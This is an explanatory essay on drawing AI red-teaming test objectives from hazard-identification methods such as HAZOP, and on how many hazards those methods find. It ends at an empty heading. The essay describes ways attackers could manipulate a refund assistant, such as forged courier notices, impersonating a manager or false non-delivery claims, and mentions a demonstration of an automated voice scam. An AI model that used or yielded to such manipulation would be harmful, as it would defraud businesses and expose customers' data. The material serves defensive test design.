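# Hazard identification methods as a source of AI misuse test objectives

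## What is a misuse test objective, and where do lists of them come from?

Misuse of an AI system is use by someone who intends harm or wants something the rules forbid them to have. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam letters is misusing it, whereas a chatbot that misleads a patient about a dose of medicine has caused an accident. Developers look for ways a system could be misused mainly through red teaming, which means testing the system by trying to make it cause harm, as an adversary would. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and the companies that build large language models (the programs behind chatbots) adopted it from them.

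Testers can't test for harm in general, so someone first has to decide which harmful outcomes they will try to bring about. A test objective records one such decision. It states who tries to obtain which harmful outcome from which system, and what counts as success. The attack method is how the tester pursues that objective. Testers often take their objectives from a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of harm categories such as hate speech, privacy violation or help with weapons. Safety engineers in older industries instead use the term hazards for sources or states of a system that can lead to harm, and they have methods for finding hazards in a design before they cause harm.

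### An example: the refund assistant

Suppose a shop's website has an assistant that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can refund up to £50 without staff approval. One misuse objective for it might be: *a customer gets the assistant to refund an order that the customer has received and intends to keep; the attempt succeeds if the money reaches the customer's account.* The actor is the customer, the system is the assistant with its order database and payment software, and the outcome is an undeserved refund. The last clause gives the success criterion.

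The objective doesn't specify the customer's attack method. The customer might claim that the parcel never came, pose as the shop's manager, or paste in a forged notice from the courier. Most of these methods would work equally well for other objectives. For example, someone who poses as the manager could be trying to get another customer's home address.

The success criterion matters because it can change the result of a test. Suppose the assistant replies that a refund is on its way, but the payment software rejects the request. A tester who reads only the reply records a success, but one who checks the account sees that the shop has lost nothing and records a failure.

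Microsoft's AI red team uses similar categories. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) breaks a test down into the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness they exploit, and the impact. In the shop's case, the forged notice is a technique, the assistant's readiness to accept a document it cannot check is a weakness, and the lost £50 is the impact. A test objective specifies the system, the actor and the impact in advance, and testers then look for the techniques and weaknesses. Microsoft's scheme covers more than misuse, because its "actor" can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

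### From policy to result

Testing usually starts with a company's policy on what its system must not do, or with a published list of risks. Someone turns the entries into objectives, and testers write prompts for each one. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then decides whether the system's response counts as a success. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes how company policies shape the goals of this work. OpenAI's policies stress legal compliance and privacy, while Meta's address election interference, as one would expect of a social media company. Other firms can use lists from bodies such as OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. Two firms with near-identical assistants may therefore test for different things.

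Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the chain a mathematical form. They wanted to know when two attack success rates (the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful) can fairly stand side by side. In their account a test rests on a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion *s*, which takes a harmful request *P* and the system's response to it and returns 1 or 0;
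- a goal distribution, which settles which harmful requests are of interest and with what weight;
- conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can afford.

Testers have no direct access to the ideal criterion and cannot try every request. They work with a finite set of requests P₁ to Pₙ, and with an imperfect judge *J* in place of *s*. The attack method comes in only at this point, as a transformation *τ* that rewrites each request, for instance by adding a suffix or putting it into code. For a system *L*, with one attempt per request, the success rate is

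ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ J( L(τ(Pᵢ)) ; Pᵢ )

A stronger attack method changes only *τ*. The judge still compares each response with the original request, so an outcome that the testers didn't request adds nothing to the success rate. Suppose the shop's testers write 200 requests, all for undeserved refunds. A weak method succeeds 10 times and a strong one 120 times. The rate rises from 5% to 60%, but the testers still don't know whether the assistant would reveal a stranger's address. Someone reading the transcripts might notice an address in one of them, but an automatic judge with criteria for refunds would miss it.

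Chouldechova and colleagues complain that researchers often go straight from a vague notion such as "safety" to datasets and judges, without defining what they are measuring. They also point out that a precise definition can still be useless, such as one that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as bad behaviour.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on how much the opening choice matters. A model rewrote five real sets of instructions for red teamers, each for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to the mind) at three levels of detail. A single attacking model then used the 45 resulting versions to launch 22,500 attacks on five target models. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the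 target model did (about 1.31).

They conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed. The experiment bears on this only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks succeeded on harms named in the instructions, all from one taxonomy, and so cannot show how many harms a list leaves out. The point about certification follows from the formula and hardly needs an experiment.

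### How testers have chosen

For most of its history, AI red teaming has had no settled way of choosing test objectives. The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues covered 104 research papers and six publicly reported exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. It found no consensus on scope, threat model or what counts as success. The six exercises more often set broad goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, than specific ones. The organisers hoped a loose brief would lead testers to explore many different risks, but some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The reviewers warn that risks that are harder to attack may have gone completely untested. Crowdworkers had perhaps 30 to 50 minutes for a task, whereas two of the exercises with expert testers ran for six or seven months.

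The reviewers also listed questions for anyone planning an exercise, including how the team identified the vulnerability it is looking for and why it prioritized that vulnerability over others.

Current practice is no more uniform. Feffer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from an open-ended request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk divided into subcategories. Some never state what would count as a harmful response. Nearly all the work on automated attacks fixes the target requests and varies the algorithm, so in the notation above, researchers have worked on *τ* and taken the *P*s as given. In the interviews reported in *Organization Matters* (2025), red teamers' strategies reflected their organisations' priorities and constraints as well as their own creativity.

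Behind this variety there are really only three places an objective can come from, and many exercises draw on more than one.

Testers can write objectives under each heading of a fixed taxonomy. This is quick, and it lets different teams test for the same things. For the refund assistant, a general taxonomy would probably supply privacy violation, fraud and abusive language, and the tester would have to work out what fraud means in a shop. But a taxonomy contains only what its makers already had in mind. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that safety benchmarks likewise measure "preexisting notions of harm", and so help little when a system gains an ability that nobody has thought through.

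Testers can also derive objectives from what the system does. Microsoft's team recommends starting with the possible impacts, considering what the system can do and where people will use it, and then working back to the routes an attacker could take. The same language model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing, and a general list of harms doesn't show this difference. Testers can also rule out objectives this way. For example, a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need a test for weapons advice. The shop's assistant can pay out money, so testers could add objectives for payments to the wrong person or of the wrong amount.

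The remaining source is open exploration, in which people or models get a loose brief and see what they can find. Microsoft's testers wondered how a scammer might use a more persuasive model, connected one to speech software, and built a working demonstration of an automated scam that could talk to its victim. Exploration can turn up harms that are on nobody's list, but it also includes bored or hurried testers repeating an easy trick. According to the 2024 review, models that search for failures relied on classifiers trained on existing datasets to recognise offensive replies. Those datasets cover only certain kinds of offensive reply, so the search was again limited by a fixed list. Whether today's much stronger models can generate good objectives themselves is a separate question.

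### An official procedure

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) combines all three sources in one official procedure. The institute published the guide in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025, after trying the method on a chatbot that answers questions using a company's own documents.

Three of the guide's fifteen steps lead from objective to result. The team first writes risk scenarios, each describing where a threat lies in the system and what damage it could do. It then develops attack scenarios, which specify the environment, the point of entry and the combination of techniques. Finally, it prepares the inputs and runs them. In one of the guide's examples, a system executes computer commands written by a language model. The risk scenario is that the system runs malicious commands and suffers damage. The attack scenario divides this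 into tests of whether a malicious prompt gets past the input filter, whether the model then writes the command, and whether the rest of the system carries it out. A risk scenario is thus close to a test objective, although it need not name an actor.

Tools help mostly with the later steps. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that automated tools have difficulty going beyond the attacks already in their database. An AI agent can devise new inputs, but someone must first give it an attack objective.

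To develop the risk scenarios, the team studies how the system is built, how people use it and which information needs protecting. It must also cover seven fixed "evaluation perspectives", including toxic output, privacy and security. Then it brainstorms with security staff, risk managers and experts in the relevant business. In an annex to the guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute applies this process to the company chatbot and produces seven risk scenarios. In one, a malicious prompt extracts confidential information, and in another, someone plants false data in the chatbot's knowledge base. Two of the seven don't involve misuse. In one of these, an administrator uploads the wrong document, and in the other, garbled input makes the answers unstable.

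The team then rates each scenario for feasibility and impact, and uses the combined rating to decide whether to test it. In the worked example, the team set aside a scenario in which users read documents they have no right to see, after lowering its feasibility rating because the environment did not manage access rights. It also gave low priority to "Addressing High-risk Use and Unintended Use", perhaps the closest of the seven perspectives to misuse. Both decisions may have been sensible for that chatbot, but a team can evidently think of an objective and then leave it untested.

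The procedure has no rule for identifying what could go wrong with a given part of the system. For this step, the annex refers the attack planner to expert knowledge and to lists of known vulnerabilities, such as OWASP's top ten for language models. The derivation therefore depends on which experts take part and, again, on a fixed list. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues more broadly that AI red teams put little emphasis on practical threat modelling (working out who would attack, how and to what end) and should adopt a structured form of it to set their priorities.

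Chemical engineers have such a rule. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team takes each intended function of a plant and applies guide words to it, such as MORE, REVERSE and OTHER THAN, to suggest ways the plant could depart from its design. Nobody needs to have listed the resulting harm beforehand. However, engineers devised the method for pumps and valves, which don't act with intent as a person misusing a system does. Does deriving test objectives from a system's intended functions leave fewer gaps than taking them from a fixed list?

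## How does HAZOP turn an intended function into a list of deviations?

HAZOP began as a way of improving designs. In the 1960s the British chemical company ICI often used "critical examination", in which managers generate alternatives to a plan by asking what each part achieves and what they could do instead. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken Gee decided to try this on the design of a new phenol plant. His team instead used the questions to look for deviations, ways in which the finished plant might depart from its design, and their consequences. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) reports that the work took three people three days a week for four months, which is roughly 150 person-days.

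Accounts date this work to 1963 or 1964. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) explains that ICI persisted with it because the company was building much larger plants than before and having trouble with them. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. Engineers tried the developed method on a boiler plant in 1968. ICI tutors first taught it to outsiders in 1974, soon after an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. An international standard, IEC 61882, followed in 2001.

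### Working through one node

A HAZOP team starts with a drawing of the plant, usually one that shows every pipe, valve and instrument. The team divides the drawing into nodes, which it examines one at a time. A node can be a length of pipe, a vessel or, in a plant that works in batches, one step of a procedure. For each node, someone who knows the design states the design intent, meaning what that part should do and within which limits.

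In an imaginary reactor, a pump slowly adds one chemical to a vessel that already holds another. The two react and give off heat, and cold water running through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The node is the water supply. Its design intent might read: *from before the second chemical enters until the reaction has finished, send 20 cubic metres of water an hour, at no more than 25 °C, through the jacket.* The team can read four attributes from this sentence: flow, temperature, composition (it should be water) and timing. Process engineers usually call them parameters.

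The team then pairs each attribute with guide words. IEC 61882 lists eleven, and the meanings below follow the version in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016).

| Guide word | Meaning | Example for the cooling water |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intention happens, and nothing else does | No water flows |
| MORE | A quantity is too high | The water arrives at 40 °C |
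| LESS | A quantity is too low | Only 8 cubic metres an hour flow |
| AS WELL AS | The whole intention happens, with an addition | The water also carries a chemical |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | Water reaches one half of the jacket |
| REVERSE | The logical opposite happens | Water flows back out of the jacket |
| OTHER THAN | Something quite different happens instead | Steam enters the jacket |
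| EARLY | Something happens too soon by the clock | A timer starts the water an hour ahead of schedule |
| LATE | Something happens too late by the clock | The water starts ten minutes behind schedule |
| BEFORE | Something happens too soon in the sequence | The water stops before the reaction has finished |
| AFTER | Something happens too late in the sequence | The water starts after the second chemical |

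The last four guide words are easy to confuse. EARLY and LATE refer to clock time, while BEFORE and AFTER refer to the order of events. If the water and the second chemical both start ten minutes late, no harm follows. But if the chemical goes in before the water, the reactor heats up with nothing to cool it.

Some pairs of guide word and attribute make no sense. REVERSE does not apply to temperature, and PART OF the flow is hard to tell from LESS flow. Crawley recalls that in the 1980s teams tended to apply every guide word to every attribute, and became so used to this that members would object when someone left out a meaningless pair. Today the study leader can draw up a matrix of realistic pairs beforehand. This saves hours, but if the matrix omits a meaningful pair, the team may never discuss it.

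For each deviation that survives, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen, which safeguards already exist, and whether anyone needs to do something. A secretary writes the answers on a worksheet. For the cooling water, part of it might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO flow | The pump fails, or someone closes a valve by mistake | The reaction runs away and the vessel may burst | High-temperature alarm | Add a switch that stops the second chemical when the water stops |
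| LESS flow | Scale narrows the pipe | The reactor warms up and may run away | High-temperature alarm | Add a low-flow alarm |
| MORE flow | A control valve sticks open | The reactor gets too cold, so unreacted chemical builds up and may later react all at once | None | Stop the second chemical if the reactor gets too cold |
| REVERSE flow | The pump stops while other units keep the return pipe under pressure | Warm used water runs back into the jacket | None | Fit a non-return valve |
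| MORE temperature | A fan in the cooling tower fails | The water removes too little heat | High-temperature alarm | Add an alarm on the incoming water |
| AS WELL AS water | The jacket wall corrodes through | Chemicals leak into the water and reach the cooling tower | None | Test the returning water |
| OTHER THAN water | An operator opens the steam valve, because the same jacket warms the vessel at the start | Steam heats a reaction that is already hot | Written procedure | Make it impossible to open the steam valve while the second chemical is flowing |
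| Water starts AFTER the second chemical | An operator does two steps in the wrong order | Heat builds up without cooling | Written procedure | Block the second chemical until water flows |

Any engineer would have thought of the top row. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) uses the same chain of events as its example of a cascade: the cooling water fails, the reaction runs away (heat speeds it up, which produces more heat), the pressure exceeds what the vessel can take, and chemicals escape. MORE flow is less obvious, because someone who thought of the hazard as "too little cooling" would have no reason to ask about too much.

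The sample study in the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) has a similar case, set in a fictional plant that recovers kerosene by boiling it in a column and cooling the vapour in a condenser. When the team applies REVERSE to the flow at the condenser, it considers what happens after shutdown. As the column cools, it sucks air in through the vent, and the air can form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour when the plant next starts. The remedy is to feed in nitrogen.

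In the same study, the team considers one failure twice. When it examines the column, it notes that a loss of cooling water would raise the pressure but that the vent would relieve it. When it reaches the condenser, it considers the loss of cooling water again and asks for an investigation into a backup water supply. In later analysis, rearranged water pipes and a temperature sensor at the vent are judged to be enough. Because neighbouring nodes affect each other, a team often gets to consider a problem a second time.

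### People and records

The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends a HAZOP team of five to eight people, including the engineers who designed the plant and the manager who will run it, led by a chair independent of the operator. Their main job is to find problems. When a solution isn't obvious, they name someone to work on it and move on. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, advise against sessions longer than two hours. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can hit a team within five minutes, and says the leader should then stop, even halfway through a node.

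The wording of an action can matter as much as finding the hazard. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes a Danish plant for separating methanol from another product. During final checks, engineers realised that a single electronic fault could open the valve at the bottom of the boiling vessel and release hot methanol. The analysis team had found the general problem months earlier, but the action sheet was ambiguous and a partial fix had made the matter look settled.

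### Counting the candidates

The number of pairs to consider is easy to work out:

candidate deviations = nodes × attributes × guide words

The cooling-water node has four attributes, so applying eleven guide words to each gives 4 × 11 = 44 candidate deviations. A plant with 50 such nodes would have 2,200. If the nodes have different numbers of attributes, the team multiplies the total number of attributes across all nodes by eleven.

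The formula gives the number of prompts, but the number of actual deviations can be lower or higher. Discarding meaningless pairs reduces the number of deviations, while a single pair can have several readings. For example, OTHER THAN water could mean steam or antifreeze left in the pipes after winter. A team also needs to repeat the exercise for start-up, shutdown and other modes of operation, since the design intent changes with each.

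### From pipes to actions

The original HAZOP method suited large plants that run steadily for months. In a batch plant, people and controllers carry out a sequence of steps, and a flow of 20 cubic metres an hour may be right at one step and dangerous at the next. Crawley complains that in the 1980s many teams treated batch plants like continuous ones and so missed possible outcomes. Crawley argues that teams should examine each step as a separate action with its own guide words.

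Taylor and colleagues did this for the methanol plant with action error analysis. They listed the steps of the operating procedure and described how the plant should respond to each. Then they went through ten ways of getting each step wrong:

- too early, too late, or omitted;
- too much or too little;
- too long or too short;
- in the wrong direction;
- on the wrong object;
- the wrong action altogether.

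For each error, they traced the effects from one component to the next along pipes and cables, allowing for equipment that might already be faulty. The 15 steps gave 150 candidate errors. Interlocks (devices that block an action unless conditions are safe) already prevented most of the dangerous ones, and only three errors looked hazardous at first.

Most of the ten modes match a HAZOP guide word. An omitted action corresponds to NO, an action in the wrong direction to REVERSE, and an action on the wrong object to OTHER THAN. The list has no counterpart to AS WELL AS, so Taylor and colleagues' description of it as "logically complete" seems generous. An operator who opens the right valve and also opens another one has made none of the first nine errors. The tenth, "wrong action", covers this case only if it is read broadly enough to include a right action plus an extra one.

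Haugen and Rausand describe a closely related variant, the procedure HAZOP, in which the team states the intention of each step in a set of instructions and applies guide words to it. They include extra prompts for written instructions, such as UNCLEAR and STEP OMITTED. In one procedure HAZOP, included in the 2015 edition of an industry guide that Crawley helped write, the team concluded that the original procedure was itself dangerous.

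### From actions to software

Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, applies guide words to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software and systems. It relies mainly on use cases and sequence diagrams. A use case describes one service the system provides, along with the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows the messages that pass between the users and the system, in order. A message can be a spoken command, a button press or a push on a handle.

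Guiochet gives the example of a robot that helps elderly patients stand up and walk. The use case "standing up" has nine conditions, including that the robot is in front of the patient and that its battery has enough charge. Six of the guide words apply to conditions, which gives 9 × 6 = 54 candidate deviations. For the robot's position, NO means that the robot is somewhere else when the patient tries to stand, and the patient falls. For the battery, NO means that the robot starts to lift the patient without enough charge and stops halfway. OTHER THAN means that the charge is sufficient but the robot misreads it and doesn't start, which confuses the patient but causes no harm.

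Messages also have attributes: their order, timing, sender, receiver, content, and any condition for sending them. Applying OTHER THAN to the receiver gives a message sent to the wrong object. REVERSE swaps the sender and receiver. Applying MORE to the content gives a value that is too high. These prompts no longer depend on anything physical, so they would work as well for a payment as for a push on a handle.

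Guiochet reports results for three robots. The table adds together the figures for use cases and messages.

| Project | Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations that made sense | Deviations that led to a safety recommendation | Distinct hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAS | Walking aid for patients | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| PHRIENDS | Mobile arm working beside people in a factory | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
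| SAPHARI | Mobile arm that moves boxes of parts | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

Each study took one analyst less than half a month, plus reviews by a colleague and by experts on the robots. For the walking aid, HAZOP-UML identified every hazard listed by an earlier expert workshop and some new ones, including that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

Thousands of candidates shrank to a few dozen hazards, largely because many deviations lead to the same harm. A fall caused by the walking robot came up 51 times in the use case analysis and 37 times in the message analysis. Guiochet doesn't mind the repetition, since it doesn't matter which guide word reveals a hazard. Because of this repetition, an analyst can also overlook many deviations and still find the hazard.

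The proportion of deviations that made sense ranged from 6% for SAPHARI to 45% for PHRIENDS. A different analyst worked on each robot, so the gap may be due to the analysts as much as the robots. The guide words also differed greatly in usefulness. In PHRIENDS, OTHER THAN produced 95 deviations from 39 conditions, all of which made sense, while LATE produced 39 deviations, of which only three made sense.

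### Complete prompts, incomplete findings

Mocellin and colleagues warn that HAZOP's formal structure gives teams a false sense of having been comprehensive, and that nothing guarantees they have found every important deviation. In contrast, the New South Wales Department of Planning writes that guide words will explore "every conceivable way" in which operation could depart from the design, and the UK Ministry of Defence credits them on a web page with "complete coverage of all possible problems".

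There is a sense in which the guide words really are complete, and for a simple quantity one can prove it. Suppose the flow *x* should lie between *a* and *b*, both greater than zero. Any value outside that range falls into exactly one of four cases:

- *x* > *b* (MORE);
- 0 < *x* < *a* (LESS);
- *x* = 0 (NO);
- *x* < 0 (REVERSE).

No fifth case exists. A team that considers all four has therefore covered every possible deviation in the amount of flow.

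The guide words also cover every deviation in a quality such as composition, because OTHER THAN water includes every substance that isn't water. But here the guide word doesn't identify the specific substance, so someone on the team has to think of steam, for example.

HAZOP can therefore ensure that the team considers every kind of deviation, but only for the attributes it has listed and the nodes in its model. An outsider can check this if the secretary has recorded every pair of guide word and attribute. Many teams record only the pairs that revealed a problem, so nobody can tell whether the team judged an unrecorded pair harmless or skipped it. A harm taxonomy doesn't allow even this limited check, because no rule generates its categories, so an outsider can't tell where one is missing.

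A HAZOP can miss hazards that depend on something its model leaves out. Taylor and colleagues considered their HAZOP complete "in principle" for disturbances in the plant, but action error analysis of the same plant revealed new problems. They found that the operating procedures had not existed when the HAZOP team met. The team's drawing showed the valve but not the operating steps, so the team could not ask what would happen if the valve stayed open from the previous step. Guiochet's diagrams also leave out the surroundings. A robot may behave differently in poor light, but the guide words will not lead the team to consider this if light is not in the model. Guiochet adds that the whole study depends on the choice of attributes, and that nobody has a systematic way of adapting guide words to a new field.

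The promise doesn't extend to the team's answers either. Taylor and colleagues ran two HAZOPs, one on a reactor plant that was never built and one on the methanol plant. For the second, they printed common causes and remedies on the worksheets. On the equipment that the two plants had in common, the team recorded 9 disturbances the first time and 19 the second. The printed causes probably helped, especially late in the day, when patience and imagination were running low. However, the team had also learned from the first study, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

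Counting prompts therefore cannot show how many hazards a team has missed. Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring this directly would be circular, because it requires a complete list of the hazards. They propose instead comparing a method's results with those of another method, with accidents at similar plants, or with problems that occur once the plant is running.

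## What share of the hazards does a HAZOP find?

Published estimates range from about a third to 95%. The teams differed in skill and available time, but much of the variation comes from researchers using different substitutes for a complete list of hazards, since the same HAZOP can score low against one substitute and high against another.

### Completeness and discrimination

Taylor and colleagues, who studied the Danish methanol plant, give two definitions of completeness. One is the share of the potential sources of risk that an analysis finds. The other is the share of the actual risk, measured as expected loss. The expected loss from a hazard is the probability that it leads to harm multiplied by the cost of that harm. If hazard *i* has a yearly probability *pᵢ* and a cost *Lᵢ*, then

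completeness by number = (hazards found) / (all hazards)

completeness by expected loss = (Σ pᵢLᵢ over the hazards found) / (Σ pᵢLᵢ over all hazards)

The share of hazards found by number can be very different from the share found by expected loss. Suppose the shop's refund assistant has ten hazards. Nine of them cost the shop an average of £100 a year each, and the tenth, a way of diverting other customers' refunds, costs an average of £9,100. Someone who finds only the nine small ones has found 90% of the hazards by number but only 9% by expected loss. A company presumably cares more about the money, but nearly every study counts hazards because counting doesn't require knowing their probabilities.

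Discrimination is the share of reported hazards that later prove to be real. Taylor and colleagues wanted this figure alongside completeness because a team can easily "find" many hazards by writing that each part of a plant may be a threat, while confirming a threat takes much more work. If a team reports 12 hazards for the refund assistant and 9 prove real, its discrimination is 75%. Meaningless pairs of guide word and attribute don't lower the score because the team discards them before reporting.

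To estimate the share of hazards a HAZOP finds, researchers need a reference list of hazards to compare it with. The list can come from another method, past accidents, later operation or a second team's separate analysis of the same design. All of these lists have gaps. Another method is complete at best within narrow limits, accident reports cover only what has already gone wrong somewhere, and a second team may miss the same hazards as the first. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, adds that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated, which a percentage cannot show.

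Safeguards are an exception, because the plant's drawings show them. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared the alarms, automatic controls, shutdown systems and relief valves listed on the worksheets of sixteen HAZOPs with those on the drawings. The HAZOPs covered similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia. Completeness varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method, and it tended to improve when companies repeated a study. The result concerns safeguards, not hazards, but if teams omit safeguards that are on the drawings, they are unlikely to list every hazard, because no drawing shows the hazards.

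### The methanol plant

Taylor and colleagues wanted to test the methods as well as make the plant safe, so they set the procedures in advance and analysed the plant in more detail than a company normally would. The plant was a computer-controlled batch distillation unit of about 5,000 litres. The team consisted of the design engineer, the plant's safety officer and two risk analysts.

They began with a HAZOP, using the plant's "volumes" as nodes. A volume is any space that can be closed off and in which material or energy can build up. Next, they did an action error analysis of the operating procedure. As a cross-check, they went through a hazard tree, a branching checklist of accident types that drew on about 2,000 accident reports. Finally, the safety officer checked the plant itself as it neared operation.

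The study gives its results as running totals for the hazards that an analyst could identify from the diagrams. There were about 200 such hazards, so the results can be converted roughly into numbers of hazards.

| Analysis, in order | Running total | Approximate number of hazards | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% | 70 | 25 |
| Action error analysis | 99% | 198 | 45 |
| Hazard tree | 99.5% | 199 | 1.5 |
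| Safety officer's checks | 100% | 200 | 24 |

The totals are cumulative, so they give an individual score only for the HAZOP. Action error analysis added 64 percentage points, but it might also have found many of the first 70 hazards if it had come first. The design modifications were split similarly, with 12 (about a third) resulting from the HAZOP and 23 from the action error analysis.

Engineers found about twenty more hazards only when they prepared and started the plant, and could not have found them by studying the diagrams. For example, the drain taps on the steam jacket were neatly fitted, but a jet of hot water from them would have hit a neighbouring pipe and splashed the operator. A weighing machine correctly stopped the filling of a waste drum at 100 kg, but liquid left in the pipe then moved the pointer to 107 kg, where the cut-off no longer worked. An operator who pressed the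 button again could have overfilled the drum. Counting the hazards found at this stage, the desk analyses found roughly 200 of 220 hazards, or about 90%, and the HAZOP alone found about 32%.

Discrimination, the share of reported hazards that still looked significant once the plant was finished, was also about 90%. The team had therefore not reached its high total by reporting everything.

### Why 35% is not a general rate

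The HAZOP came before the operating procedures, so the team could not examine the steps that contained a large share of the 200 hazards. A plant that runs steadily for months would have fewer hazards of this kind, and a HAZOP of it should find a larger share. The action error analysis also had nearly twice as many person-hours as the HAZOP, but both analyses took about 20 minutes per new hazard.

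The total number of hazards is doubtful too. Taylor and colleagues state that their percentages rest "on the assumption that all hazards have now been found". They wrote immediately after the plant started up, called their work a "Half Term Report", and said that only several years of operation could show how well the analysis had worked. They had also left repair, maintenance and the tankers out of the study. Any hazard found later would lower every percentage in the table. Another 100 would cut the HAZOP's share to 70 out of 320, or 22%.

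Even the same people using the same method can get very different results. One team found 9 disturbances in its first HAZOP and 19 when it studied the same equipment again with printed causes, so the first study was at most 47% complete. The number of design changes for this equipment rose from 2 to 12. Besides the printed causes and the team's experience, time may explain part of the difference, because the team spent about half an hour on each volume in the first study and about an hour in the second.

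### Reliability, coverage and validity

Three years after the Danish study, a Finnish dissertation used separate teams to test HAZOP. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, had analysts study the same object in parallel without consulting each other, then compared their findings with those of other methods and with actual accidents. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, set out the three measures as ratios:

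- reliability is the number of hazards one team finds, divided by the number that all teams in the experiment find;
- coverage is the number a method finds, divided by all the hazards in the experiment that the method is supposed to look for;
- validity is the number of hazards in accident reports that the method also finds, divided by all the hazards in those reports.

HAZOP's coverage was 89% and its validity was 71%. Its reliability reached 100% in only one of three studies, and fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and "determining factors" (lasting weaknesses in safety). In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

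The drop from 100% to 50% suggests that the share of hazards a HAZOP finds depends on how finely researchers divide them. Two teams may both write "the vessel bursts" while only one notices that a blocked vent could cause it. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, likewise distinguish between missing a hazard altogether and identifying it but missing some of its causes and effects. Taylor and colleagues counted individual component failures and operator errors, and expected a more detailed search for causes to be less complete.

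Suokas's 89% coverage is also consistent with the 35% from Denmark, because coverage leaves out hazards that the method was never meant to find, whereas the Danish figure includes them. If only 80 of the 200 hazards at the methanol plant had been of a kind that its HAZOP was meant to find, coverage there would have been 70 out of 80, or 88%. Coverage helps an engineer judge whether a team applied HAZOP well, but estimating how much danger remains afterwards requires the lower figure.

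### Accidents as the reference list

Accidents are an appealing reference for checking a HAZOP because they were certainly possible. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish plants and 18 from a data bank to test HAZOP and three other methods. According to *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018), studies done after an incident commonly report that the analysis had identified only half of the important scenarios.

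Such figures can understate the share of hazards that a HAZOP found. Companies usually act on the hazards a team finds, so the accidents that still happen come disproportionately from the hazards it missed. Suppose a plant has 100 equally dangerous hazards, a HAZOP finds 80 of them, and the resulting safeguards prevent nine in ten of the accidents those 80 would have caused. For every 20 accidents from the missed hazards, there will be 8 from the others. An investigator would report that the HAZOP had foreseen only 8 of 28 accidents, or 29%, although it found 80% of the hazards. If the accidents happened before the study, the figures can instead be too high, because the team may remember the accidents.

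### When two teams study the same plant

The most favourable figures come from the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs. At several sites it had two equally expert teams analyse the same unit. It reports that their findings overlapped by 80% and that each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios the other found. The consultancy has published no data to support these figures and has a commercial interest in the method.

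It also attaches many conditions. The teams need up-to-date drawings and procedures, an experienced leader, and people who know the unit, and they must study start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The consultancy reports that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited fail the last condition, so the 5% is closer to a best case than to a typical result.

Ordinary HAZOPs seem to agree much less. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) compared the HAZOPs of two processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in the HAZOP of only one site as in those of all the sites. If three sites each had the same independent chance *p* of finding any given hazard, the chance that exactly one found it would be 3p(1 − p)², and the chance that all three did would be p³. These are equal when *p* is about 0.63, so each HAZOP would be finding about 63%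 of the hazards. This is only a rough guide, because some hazards are easier to spot than others and, as Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge, facilities described as identical usually differ.

A second review can also use a different method. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) compared the results of real HAZOPs in the oil and gas industry with those of a structured what-if review done with "cold eyes", meaning by people new to the design. It argues that companies pay too little attention to hazards their reviews miss, and too often treat completing a HAZOP as a formality. Because the comparison changed both the people and the method, either could explain a difference in the results.

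### Do teams at least find the serious hazards?

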